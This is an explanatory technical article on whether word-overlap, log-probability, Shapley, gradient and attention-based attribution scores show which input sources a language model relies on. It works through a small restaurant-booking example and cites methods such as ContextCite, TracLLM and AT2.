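# Do word-overlap and log-probability scores show which inputs a language model relies on?

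## What it means for a model to rely on part of its input

Attribution scores are meant to measure how much each part of a language model's input contributed to a given answer. They matter when a model has been given many documents and someone wants to know which ones it used. Overlap scores, which take the least compute, count the words that the answer shares with each document. Another kind that takes little compute is based on the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer. More compute-intensive methods change the input, run the model again and observe the effect.

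Such scores have practical uses. Someone checking a citation wants to know whether the cited passage produced the claim or merely agrees with it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) used attribution scores to help verify statements, to prune a long input to the parts that matter, and to find text that an attacker had planted to steer the response. AI agents that keep notes between sessions also need to decide which notes to keep and fetch. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) points out that the usual signals (how recent a memory is, how relevant it looks, and how often the agent retrieves it) don't measure how much the memory helps once retrieved. The memory system in *MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each retrieved memory after the answer and raises the priority of the high scorers.

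### One text, many sources

A language model takes a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and continues it. Software assembles that sequence from parts such as the operator's instructions, the user's question, passages from a search engine, the output of a tool and notes from an earlier session. Supplying a model with retrieved passages is called retrieval-augmented generation. To study attribution, researchers divide the sequence into sources. A source can be a document, a sentence, a stored memory or a whole earlier session. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly work with sentences.

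At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens before it. To generate an answer, the software picks a token, appends it and repeats. The same machinery works on an answer that already exists: append the answer's own tokens one by one, whatever the model would have picked, and read off the probability of each. This is teacher forcing. Multiplying the probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

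$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) = \sum_{i} \log p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

Here $C$ is the set of sources, $Q$ the question and $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ the tokens of the answer $R$. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.4 and a log-probability of about −0.92. Longer answers get lower log-probabilities just because they have more tokens, so some methods divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) does this in a method for finding facts that a summary left out.

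Teacher forcing is useful for attribution because it keeps the answer fixed while the input varies. It gives the probability the model would assign to the same answer if a passage were removed.

### Support, reliance and internal processing

Suppose a user asks when a stadium opened. Two retrieved passages, A and B, both give the year as 1932, and the model answers "1932". Saying that the model used passage A could mean that A agrees with the answer, or that the answer would have been different if A had been different. It could also be a claim about what the model's layers did with A's tokens while producing the answer.

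A source supports an answer when the two agree. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call the search for supporting sources corroborative attribution. A source corroborates an answer if it contains the answer word for word, if the answer paraphrases it, or if the answer follows from it. Corroboration doesn't depend on which model produced the answer, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence from a different model.

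In the same framework, contributive attribution concerns what the model would have done without the source. Worledge and colleagues defined it for training documents, where the comparison is with a second model trained without the document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to the input, where the comparison takes far less compute because the same model can be run again with the source removed. An answer relies on a source in this sense if some specified change to the source would change the answer.

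A model can rely on a sentence that doesn't support its output. When it misreads a sentence and states something false, that sentence caused the statement, even though nothing in the input supports it. A passage can also support a statement without the model relying on it. In the stadium example, passage A supports "1932", but B would have been enough.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, turned the distinction into a test. They gave models a question along with a hint, such as a user's suggested answer, then withheld the hint and asked four more times. The hint counts as influential if the original answer matched it and at most one of the four new answers did. If three or more still matched, the model would have given the same answer anyway. If exactly two matched, the case is not scored. They also tested a shortcut that credits the hint whenever the answer agrees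 with it. Its balanced accuracy was 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.50, but this success came from wrong hints, which a model rarely repeats unless the hint influenced it. Among answers that agree with the hint, the shortcut always credits the hint, so it is at chance by construction. A test set full of false sources can inflate any score based on agreement in the same way.

Word overlap is a weak guide even to whether a text supports a claim. Jaccard overlap is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in both together. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims paired with evidence, *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.064 for evidence that supports a claim and 0.055 for evidence that refutes it. Both kinds of evidence use the claim's vocabulary. Inferring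 reliance from an overlap score therefore requires two unsafe assumptions, that shared words indicate agreement and that agreement indicates dependence.

Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page from an interpretability research group, says that input attribution shows what the model used but not how the model processed it. Zhou and colleagues likewise say that their test measures dependence, not internal reliance. In the stadium case, the model's layers may well have extracted the year from both passages, even though deleting either one would change nothing.

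There is decent evidence that a model's hidden states, the intermediate numbers it computes, carry at least a coarse trace of where a fact came from. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained small classifiers on hidden states to tell whether a completion came from the passage or from memory. They removed a name from the passage if the model could already recall it and left it in otherwise, so that each completion had only one possible source. The classifiers reached a macro-F1 of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording gives away only part of the answer. These results don't identify the passage or show that editing it would have changed the answer.

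### Faithful and plausible explanations

A highlighted passage that contains the answer's own words looks like a good explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that is unrelated to how the model made the prediction.

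An explanation can also be useful without showing what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Every explanation would be false, but users would still make better decisions because the nicer-looking explanations go with the correct answers.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. People can't see whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, and if they could, they wouldn't need the explanation. Human-provided correct answers are suspect for a related reason, because an explanation method should also work when the model is wrong. For attribution scores, this rules out a common test in which annotators mark the passage that contains the answer and a score is rated by whether it picks out that passage. Such a test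 measures whether the passage supports the answer, whereas a score is faithful if it matches the model's actual reliance, even when the result makes no sense to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every method to fail somewhere, so they argue for asking how faithful a method is on particular tasks and inputs instead of looking for a single counterexample.

### What the model already knew

The model could also have learned the year 1932 in training. Facts that a model learned in training and can state without a source are called its parametric knowledge, after its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Whenever an answer agrees with a source, the model may have used parametric knowledge instead of the source.

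It also makes low scores hard to interpret. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a documentation passage correctly saying that a function works in version 1 of the pandas library. If the model knows this from training, removing the passage barely affects the answer, and the passage scores near zero. To study the effect, they fine-tuned models on a set of documents and compared how four attribution methods ranked sources before and after. The rankings changed a good deal, with agreement of 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings.

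Trinh and colleagues regard this as unfaithful. They think a passage that contains the needed knowledge should keep its score even if the model's weights contain it too. That is reasonable to want, but it describes something closer to support than to reliance. If the model no longer needs the passage, a measure of reliance *should* fall. However, a near-zero score can mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that it is relevant but its content is already in the model's weights, so a system that discards low-scoring passages will throw away evidence that a reader needs to check the answer.

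A model can rely on retrieved passages even when it could answer from memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a number in the passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model had followed the passages if it repeated the false number, and had answered from memory if it gave the original. Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized model, could produce the original number without any passages for 220 claims, but it followed the edited passages for 191 of them.

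### Compared with what?

"The answer relied on passage A" is incomplete until someone says what would have stood in A's place. The passage could be missing, or neutral text could fill the gap, or the passage could say something else. Here is how the stadium example might go with a model that remembers the date but defers to documents:

| Change to the input | New answer | Reliance on the changed text? |
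| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete passage A | 1932, from passage B | No |
| Delete both passages | 1932, from memory | No |
| Replace both with "no records found" | "I don't know" | Yes |
| Edit both to say 1951 | 1951 | Yes |

None of these verdicts is a mistake. They answer different questions about one model and one answer.

Many explanation methods face this choice of how to remove part of the input. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) identifies 26 existing methods that work by simulating removal, and its companion paper, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), treats the manner of removal as one of three choices that define a method. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the tokens, and note that they could have used a placeholder instead. *COFT* (2026), a method for reducing bias in model outputs, replaces the tokens with the same number of neutral ones, because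 deleting them would disturb the syntax and swapping them for other text would add new content. But neutral tokens can also be odd inputs, and *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that some kinds of masking add artificial information. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to fill the gap with fluent text and leaves every other word unchanged. Gradient methods, which estimate the effect of small changes mathematically, have a similar problem. Several of them compare the input with a "baseline" such as padding or random text, and according to the Bau Lab page, the choice of baseline can change the scores dramatically.

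Abbas and colleagues tested whether deletion could predict the outcome of their edits. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. Leave-one-out, which deletes one passage at a time and keeps the others, reached only 0.541 to 0.667 across six models. They explain this result by saying that deletion withdraws support from every candidate answer at once, while an edit forces a choice between two. After a deletion, the model can also answer from the remaining passages or from memory.

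Karkehabadi and colleagues found no such gap. To test whether a summary covers a particular fact in its source, they measured how much the summary's likelihood changed when they altered that fact. Deletion gave an AUROC of 0.731 to 0.787 across four models, and replacement with a false alternative gave 0.713 to 0.779. This is compatible with the earlier result. The summaries came from records of meetings, whose details a model is unlikely to know from training, and the correct labels recorded whether the summary contained the fact, not whether an edit would change what the model wrote. Deletion and editing probably diverge most when the model can get the answer from somewhere else.

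In the same experiment, rewording the fact without changing its meaning also changed the likelihood, so some of what looks like reliance on a fact is sensitivity to its wording. Subtracting the effect of rewording left an AUROC of only 0.591 to 0.624.

### The question in testable form

To test whether a model relies on a source, we change that source in a specified way, keep the question and the other sources the same, and run the model again to see whether its answer changes. An attribution score is faithful, for that kind of change, to the extent that it predicts whether the answer changes.

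The last choice is what counts as a change in the answer. A researcher can have the model write a new answer and compare it with the old one, or use teacher forcing to check whether the old answer became less probable. Worledge and colleagues illustrate the difference with the diameter of the moon. If the answer changes from "3,475 kilometers" to "3,475,000 meters", the meaning is the same, but the probability of the original wording may have dropped a lot.

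The name "logprob attribution" covers two quantities that behave very differently under this test. A likelihood drop is how much the log-probability of a fixed answer falls when a source is removed. A confidence score is the log-probability of the answer with all sources present. Suppose an answer has probability 0.95 with a passage and 0.94 without it. Confidence is high, and the drop is about 0.01. If another answer has probability 0.40 with the passage and 0.01 without it, confidence is much lower but the drop is about 3.7, so the passage mattered only in this second case.

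Experiments support this. In the summary task of Karkehabadi and colleagues, likelihood under the unaltered source reached an AUROC of 0.581 to 0.603, while the change in likelihood, averaged over several edits of the fact, reached 0.764 to 0.825. Abbas and colleagues measured the log-probability of the disputed number. With the passages present, it scored between 0.457 and 0.576 on five of six models, which is about what guessing gives (the sixth had only six positive cases). The change in log-probability when the passages were removed scored 0.695 to 0.855. But the log-probability with no passages at all did nearly as well on most of the models, so much of the signal reflected what the model knew beforehand.

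This distinction is easy to miss in a working system. By default, Anand and colleagues credit each memory according to the share of its words that appear in the answer. When the system runs without reference answers, they apply this credit only if the answer's average token probability, with all memories present, is at least 0.80. That probability measures the model's confidence in the answer. A model that could already answer without the memories would easily reach the threshold, and any memories that happened to share words with the answer would still get credit.

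## How overlap, log-probability and gradient scores are computed

Most of the scores can be worked out by hand for a small invented example. An assistant keeps notes from earlier sessions, and two of them mention Dana. In session A it noted that Dana cannot eat shellfish, and in session B that Dana wanted to book dinner for Friday. The user asks whether to book Ocean Grill or Casa Verde for Dana on Friday, and the model answers "Book Casa Verde for Dana on Friday". A person would guess that the shellfish note led to this choice.

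### Counting shared words

Computing an overlap score requires only the answer and the source text. A program converts both to lower case, splits them into words and usually drops stop words (very common words such as "for" and "on"). The answer becomes {book, casa, verde, dana, friday}, session A becomes {dana, cannot, eat, shellfish} and session B becomes {dana, wanted, book, dinner, friday}.

Write $W(x)$ for the set of distinct words in a text $x$. For an answer $R$ and a source $s$, Jaccard overlap $J$ and unigram recall $U$ are

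$$J = \frac{|W(R) \cap W(s)|}{|W(R) \cup W(s)|}, \qquad U = \frac{|W(R) \cap W(s)|}{|W(s)|}$$

Unigram recall, which Anand and colleagues use to credit memories, is the share of the source's words that appear in the answer. Session A shares one word with the answer, "dana", which gives a unigram recall of 1/4. The two texts have eight distinct words between them, so their Jaccard overlap is 1/8. Session B shares three words with the answer, for a unigram recall of 3/5 and a Jaccard overlap of 3/7.

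Session B scores better on both measures. But the three words it shares with the answer, "book", "dana" and "friday", are all in the question, so the answer would probably contain them even without session B.

The scores also depend on what counts as the same word. If session B had read "Dana wanted a dinner booking on Friday", exact matching would miss "booking", and B's recall would fall to 0.40. Stemming, which cuts words down to their roots, would restore the match. Some programs compare pieces of words instead. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) compares two model outputs by computing the Jaccard overlap between their sets of sub-word tokens, which come from the model's tokenizer. Whether it compares words or tokens, Jaccard overlap ignores order and repetition. For example, "Casa Verde, not Ocean Grill" and "Ocean Grill,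 not Casa Verde" contain the same words, so their Jaccard overlap is 1.

Removing stop words can change recall substantially. A third session, C, reads "Parking is free on Sunday for residents". With stop words included, it shares "on" and "for" with the answer, so its recall is 2/7, or 0.29, which is higher than the shellfish note's 0.25. Removing stop words lowers its recall to zero. However, some stop-word lists include "cannot", and removing it from session A leaves {dana, eat, shellfish}, which could just as well come from a note that Dana loves shellfish.

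Length also has a large effect. If the shellfish remark were part of a session with 40 distinct words, and "dana" were still the only shared one, recall would drop from 0.25 to 0.025. A note containing only the word "Dana" would have a recall of 1. Jaccard overlap is also low whenever one set is much larger than the other. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), which compares the web pages that different AI search engines cite, therefore also reports containment, the number of shared items divided by the size of the smaller set. Containment for the 40-word session would be 1/5. Splitting the input into sentences rather than whole sessions can therefore change how the sources rank, regardless of what the model does.

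BM25, a ranking formula from search engines, corrects for both common words and length. Used for attribution, it treats the answer as a search query:

$$\text{BM25}(R, s) = \sum_{w \in W(R)} \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{N - n_w + 0.5}{n_w + 0.5}\right) \cdot \frac{f_{w,s}\,(k_1 + 1)}{f_{w,s} + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,|s|/\bar{L}\right)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of sources, $n_w$ the number that contain the word $w$, $f_{w,s}$ the number of times $w$ occurs in source $s$, $|s|$ the source's length and $\bar{L}$ the average length. The logarithm gives more weight to words found in fewer sources. The fraction rises each time a word is repeated, but by less each time, and it is lower for longer sources. With the common settings $k_1 = 1.2$ and $b = 0.75$, and only sessions A and B in the collection, A scores 0.19 and B scores 1.50. BM25 widens B's lead because "book" and "friday", which are in only one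 session, get more weight than "dana", which is in both.

Overlap scores all take almost no compute and require no access to the model. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses word overlap to weight the votes of several attempts by a search agent, which takes about 0.3 milliseconds per attempt. Comparing embeddings instead, which are vectors that a neural network computes to represent meaning, took roughly 100,000 times as much compute. The paper usually scores overlap by recall, but it also tries Jaccard overlap, BM25 and other variants.

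### The confidence score and the likelihood drop

The other scores require the model's probabilities. Suppose the answer has probability 0.90 with both sessions in the input, 0.30 without session A, 0.88 without session B and 0.28 with neither.

The confidence score uses only the first of these numbers. Anand and colleagues convert it to an average probability per token, the geometric mean:

$$\text{Conf}(R) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \log p(r_j \mid C, Q, r_1, \ldots, r_{j-1})\right)$$

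If the answer has seven tokens, this is $0.90^{1/7}$, or about 0.985. Software can record it while the model writes the answer, with almost no extra computation. But it is one number for the whole answer, so it can't rank sources A and B.

The likelihood drop gives each source its own number. In leave-one-out form, it is

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus \{s_i\}, Q)$$

where $C \setminus \{s_i\}$ is the set of sources without $s_i$. For session A, the drop is $\ln(0.90/0.30) = 1.10$. For session B, it is $\ln(0.90/0.88) = 0.02$. This reverses the overlap ranking: B has more of the answer's words, but removing A makes the answer far less likely.

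A drop can be negative, as it probably would be for "Casa Verde" if we deleted a note that Dana loves Ocean Grill, because the answer would become more likely. Trinh and colleagues set negative drops to zero and turn the rest into shares, which in our example gives A 98% and B 2%. They then label any source with less than an equal share as covered mainly by parametric knowledge. That label would be wrong for session B, whose drop is small because the question already mentions Dana, Friday and a booking.

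Definitions of the score differ slightly. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) subtracts probabilities instead of log-probabilities, which gives 0.60 for A and 0.02 for B. The two versions always rank the sources for a single answer in the same order, but they can disagree across answers. For example, a fall from 0.90 to 0.60 is larger than a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 in probability (0.30 against 0.01), but smaller in log-probability (0.41 against 0.69). *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) averages the log-probability over the answer's tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method can also score part of an answer, by computing the probability of the selected tokens given everything before them. This would suit Dana's case, since only the words "Casa Verde" express the choice.

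There are other ways to remove a source besides deleting it or replacing it with neutral filler. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses, for comparison, a method that overwrites the sentence with end-of-text markers. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the token's position but lets its value be any token in the vocabulary.

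Computing the likelihood drop requires teacher forcing, which some commercial services don't allow because they return only generated text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues instead generate a new answer after each deletion and measure its similarity to the original, for example with embeddings or with a classifier that judges whether one text implies the other. Wang and colleagues use BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases and so has some of the same problems as overlap scores. If the model without session A writes "Book Ocean Grill for Dana on Friday", five of the seven words are unchanged, although the decision is the opposite.

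### Comparing whole distributions

The likelihood drop uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. At each position, though, the model also assigns probabilities to every token that it did not write. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, use all of them in a method called ARC-JSD. They delete one sentence at a time, as in leave-one-out, and add up the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position of the answer:

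$$\text{JSD}(s_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{|R|} \text{JSD}\big(P_j \,\|\, P_j^{(-i)}\big), \qquad \text{JSD}(P \,\|\, P') = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P' \,\|\, M)$$

$P_j$ is the distribution at position $j$ with all sources present, $P_j^{(-i)}$ is the distribution without source $i$, and $M$ is their average. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_x P(x)\ln(P(x)/M(x))$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so no single token can dominate the total as it can with log-probabilities.

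Suppose the sessions affect only the choice of restaurant and the model assigns probability to only two restaurants. Removing session A then changes the distribution from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.30, 0.70), a divergence of 0.205. Removing only session B changes it from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.88, 0.12), a divergence of 0.0005.

The ranking agrees with the likelihood drop here, but the two scores measure different things. A divergence is never negative, so a note in favour of Ocean Grill could get a high score for "Casa Verde" even though it made that answer less likely. A source can also score above zero by shifting probability among restaurants that the model didn't choose, without changing the probability of the answer.

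### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Leave-one-out takes one pass through the model for each source, plus one for the full input. Each pass takes longer when the input is longer, so doubling the number of sources roughly quadruples the compute. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) describes a set of shortcuts that reduce it.

One way to speed this up is to reuse earlier computations. A token's internal state depends only on the tokens before it, so deleting source 50 leaves the model's processing of the first 49 unchanged. Storing the results of that processing saves about half the arithmetic in theory and made the computation 1.6 times faster in practice, with almost no effect on the scores.

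Deleting whole paragraphs first saves more computation, because individual sentences then need to be scored only in the paragraphs with the largest drops. This works if a paragraph's drop is close to the sum of its sentences' drops. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, the correlation between the two was 0.97.

Liu and colleagues also use a small model to estimate a large model's scores. The large model writes the answer, and a small model from the same family computes how much less likely that answer becomes after each deletion. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. For more accuracy, the small model can discard most of the sources and the large model can rescore the rest.

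Together, the shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, and about 30 times faster than generating the answer. But a score from a small model measures the small model's reliance. I would trust it least when the large model has memorized a fact that the small one must get from the source, because deleting the source would then affect the two models differently.

### Random deletions and Shapley values

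ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, deletes many sources at once. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random subset of the sources, keeping each with probability one half.
2. Compute the probability $p$ of the original answer given only that subset.
3. Convert it to log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat, then fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sources were present. Each source's weight is its score.

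The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so sets many weights to zero. This suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few sources, and it lets the method use fewer deletions than there are sources. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted weights for 98 sentences using 32 random subsets.

With two sessions, A and B, there are four subsets. The probability is 0.90 with both sessions, 0.88 with only A, 0.30 with only B and 0.28 with neither. An ordinary linear fit to the log-odds of these probabilities gives A a weight of 2.99 and B a weight of 0.15. LASSO would shrink both weights, and a strong enough penalty would reduce B's to zero.

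A typical ContextCite subset leaves out half of the input, so the weights describe the model's behaviour on inputs quite unlike the one it answered from. C-LIME, a variant by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, stays closer to the original input by removing only a few units at a time, but it needs more runs, typically five or ten times the number of units.

An average input in MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions, has 93.6 sentences. For an input of that length, ContextCite with 256 subsets takes about 1.4 times the compute of ARC-JSD, if each of the 256 passes covers half the sentences. Li and colleagues estimate a factor of 7.5, using $(256/|C|)^2$, where $|C|$ is the number of sentences, but their formula for ContextCite ignores the length of the input.

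Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a source's effect over every possible set of other sources:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{s_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{s_i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of sources and $v(S)$ is the value of a subset, for example the answer's probability given only those sources. The formula gives the average change in value when $s_i$ is added, taken over every possible order of adding the sources one by one. Adding session A raises the probability from 0.28 to 0.88 if it comes first and from 0.30 to 0.90 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.60. Session B's is 0.02. Both values equal the leave-one-out differences in probability.

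Leave-one-out and Shapley averaging give different results when sources overlap in content. For example, two notes might both record the shellfish problem, with a probability of 0.90 if either or both are present and 0.30 if neither is. Leave-one-out gives each note zero, because removing one still leaves the other. Shapley averaging gives each 0.30, because the first note added gets the whole increase of 0.60, and each note comes first in half the orderings.

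Twenty sources have more than a million subsets, so in practice programs sample random orders of the sources. Each order takes about one model pass per source. Wang and colleagues timed several methods with an 8-billion-parameter model on documents averaging about 11,000 words, split into 100-word passages. Leave-one-out took 192 seconds per answer, and Shapley values took 456 seconds with only five random orders. Using each passage alone as the input took 4 seconds because the inputs were short, but this method misses passages that matter only in combination.

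TracLLM searches for the $K$ most important texts by scoring groups of texts. It splits the input into somewhat more than $K$ groups, computes a Shapley value for each, and keeps the $K$ highest-scoring groups. It then splits those in half and repeats the process until each group holds one text. For 200 texts and $K = 5$, this takes at most 58 group evaluations per random order instead of 200.

TracLLM also replaces the usual average with an average over only the largest increases, for example the top 20%. Wang and colleagues justify this with the example of two statements, "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie". Each helps the model conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie only if the other is already present, so averaging over all the increases lowers its score. TracLLM's score is closer to the most a text can contribute under favourable conditions, so it is no longer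 a Shapley value, and random noise can inflate it.

They prove that the group search with ordinary Shapley values finds every responsible text in two idealised cases, provided $K$ is at least the number of responsible texts. In one case, the model gives the answer only if all of those texts are present, and in the other, any one of them is enough.

### Gradients

Gradient methods calculate how the output would respond to a very small change in the input, whereas every method since the confidence score has involved changing the input and running the model again. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. One backward pass through the network gives the slope of the answer's log-probability with respect to all of those numbers. This requires access to the model's weights.

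The simplest score is the size of the gradient. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this as a baseline for ContextCite, adding up the absolute slopes for a source's tokens. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the corresponding number in the embedding:

$$g_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is an input number and $F$ is the output to explain. This is a straight-line estimate of the effect of reducing $x_i$ to zero. In *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), the version for a whole token is the length of the vector of these products, which discards their signs, and $F$ is the target token's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability.

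The gradient estimate can be wrong. Suppose session A is scaled by a factor that runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and the answer's log-odds rise linearly with that factor. At 1, the slope of the log-probability is 0.30, so the estimated effect of removing session A is 0.30, but the true likelihood drop is 1.10. The estimate is too low because the answer's probability is already 0.90 at that point, where small changes in session A barely affect it.

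Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the slope along a path from a baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For session A, the slope is 2.13 when the session is absent, 1.03 when it is halfway present and 0.30 when it is fully present. The average slope over the whole path from absent to fully present is 1.10, which exactly equals the likelihood drop.

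That exact match depends on fading in session A alone. The method usually fades in every token together, so the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the full input and its output on the baseline, and session A's share may not equal its own likelihood drop. The method also approximates the integral with a limited number of steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* uses 20 steps, starting from the embedding of an end-of-text marker, so it needs 20 backward passes instead of one.

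### Bounding the error of leave-one-out estimates

The slope is only the first term of a Taylor series, which approximates a curve using successively higher derivatives. For session A's dial, one term gives an estimated drop of 0.30, two terms give 0.72 and three give 1.06, close to the true drop of 1.10. In November 2026, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues used this idea in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* to estimate every leave-one-out value at once, with a proven limit on the error.

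They give each source a weight from 0 (present) to 1 (deleted) and gradually mask the model's attention to the source as the weight rises. One backward pass gives the first-order term for every source. The higher-order terms are harder, because they include interactions between sources, and the number of interactions explodes. Liaw and colleagues therefore change all the weights together along a random direction $g$ and calculate how the slopes respond. For the term of order $r$, they use the identity

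$$\mathbb{E}_g\!\left[\frac{T^{(r)}[e_i, g, \ldots, g]\;\bar{g}_i^{\,r-1}}{(r-1)!}\right] = T^{(r)}[e_i, \ldots, e_i]$$

$T^{(r)}$ holds the coefficients of order $r$, $e_i$ is the direction that deletes only source $i$, and $\bar{g}_i$ is the complex conjugate of $g$'s component for that source. Averaging over random directions cancels the interactions with other sources and leaves the source's own term. The algorithm trims the extremes from several such samples and averages the rest. It then deletes the sources with the largest estimated errors one by one to get their exact values.

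The number of model evaluations needed for an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, with 99% probability, is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ and doesn't depend on the number of sources. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm using the same kind of query can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee holds only if the model is "stable", meaning that the higher-order coefficients shrink fast enough. Session A's dial would fail this condition, since its first four terms are 0.30, 0.42, 0.34 and 0.15. A practical remedy is to measure the effect of such a dominant source by actually deleting it, and to estimate only the others. Liaw and colleagues did this with a 1-billion-parameter model given twelve short news items, one of which contained the answer. After they deleted that item, the estimated size of the coefficients for the remaining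 eleven fell over the four orders they checked. This is encouraging, but they tested only one prompt, and they note that deleting all twelve items in turn may be faster at this scale.

The constants are also large. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the proof's settings require roughly 3,000 exact deletions in addition to the random directions, so the proven saving applies only to very long inputs. The experiment used eight random directions per trial, which suggests the method may need far fewer evaluations than the proof's settings require.

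### Attention weights

Transformer language models contain many attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each new token, a head assigns weights that sum to 1 across the tokens so far. The simplest attention score for a source is the total weight on its tokens, averaged over all heads. The model computes these weights anyway, although some fast implementations don't store them.

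Attention heads track different things, but a plain average weights them equally. Suppose one head mostly tracks repeated words and puts a weight of 0.05 on session A and 0.45 on session B, while another tracks dietary facts and puts 0.30 on A and 0.05 on B. The average is 0.175 for A and 0.25 for B, so B scores higher, as it did with word overlap.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn how much to trust each head. Their method, AT2, gives a source $s$ the score

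$$\text{AT2}(s) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to the source, averaged over the answer's tokens, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the learned coefficient. With coefficients of 0.1 for the repeated-word head and 0.9 for the dietary one, session A scores 0.275 and session B 0.09.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry learn the coefficients from ablations. For each training example, they mask random subsets of the input and record the probability of the original answer, as in ContextCite. They then fit the coefficients so that the scores predict those probabilities as well as possible. With 2,000 examples and 32 ablations each, training takes about 64,000 forward passes. Afterwards, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the software has to recompute the attention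 weights. ContextCite, at 32 passes per answer, would need as much computation as AT2 after about 2,000 answers, and more after that. But AT2 only predicts what ablation would show, using coefficients that worked on other examples, and doesn't test the prediction on the answer it scores.

### What each score reads, costs and changes

In this table, $n$ is the number of sources and a pass is one run of the model over the input and answer.

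| Score | What it reads | Cost per answer | Does it intervene on the model's input? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jaccard overlap, unigram recall, BM25 | Words of the answer and the sources | Almost nothing | No |
| Confidence score | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | Almost nothing if recorded during generation, otherwise one pass | No |
| Likelihood drop (leave-one-out) | Probability of the answer | $n + 1$ passes, fewer with AttriBoT | Yes, deletes one source at a time |
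| ARC-JSD | Full next-token distributions | $n + 1$ passes | Yes, deletes one sentence at a time |
| ContextCite | Probability of the answer | Typically 32 to 256 passes over about half the input | Yes, deletes random subsets |
| Shapley values | Probability of the answer | About $n$ passes per random order, fewer with TracLLM | Yes, adds sources in random orders |
| Gradient times input | Slopes at the real input | One forward and one backward pass | No |
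| Integrated gradients | Slopes between a baseline and the real input | One forward and one backward pass per step, for example 20 | Yes, blends the input with a baseline |
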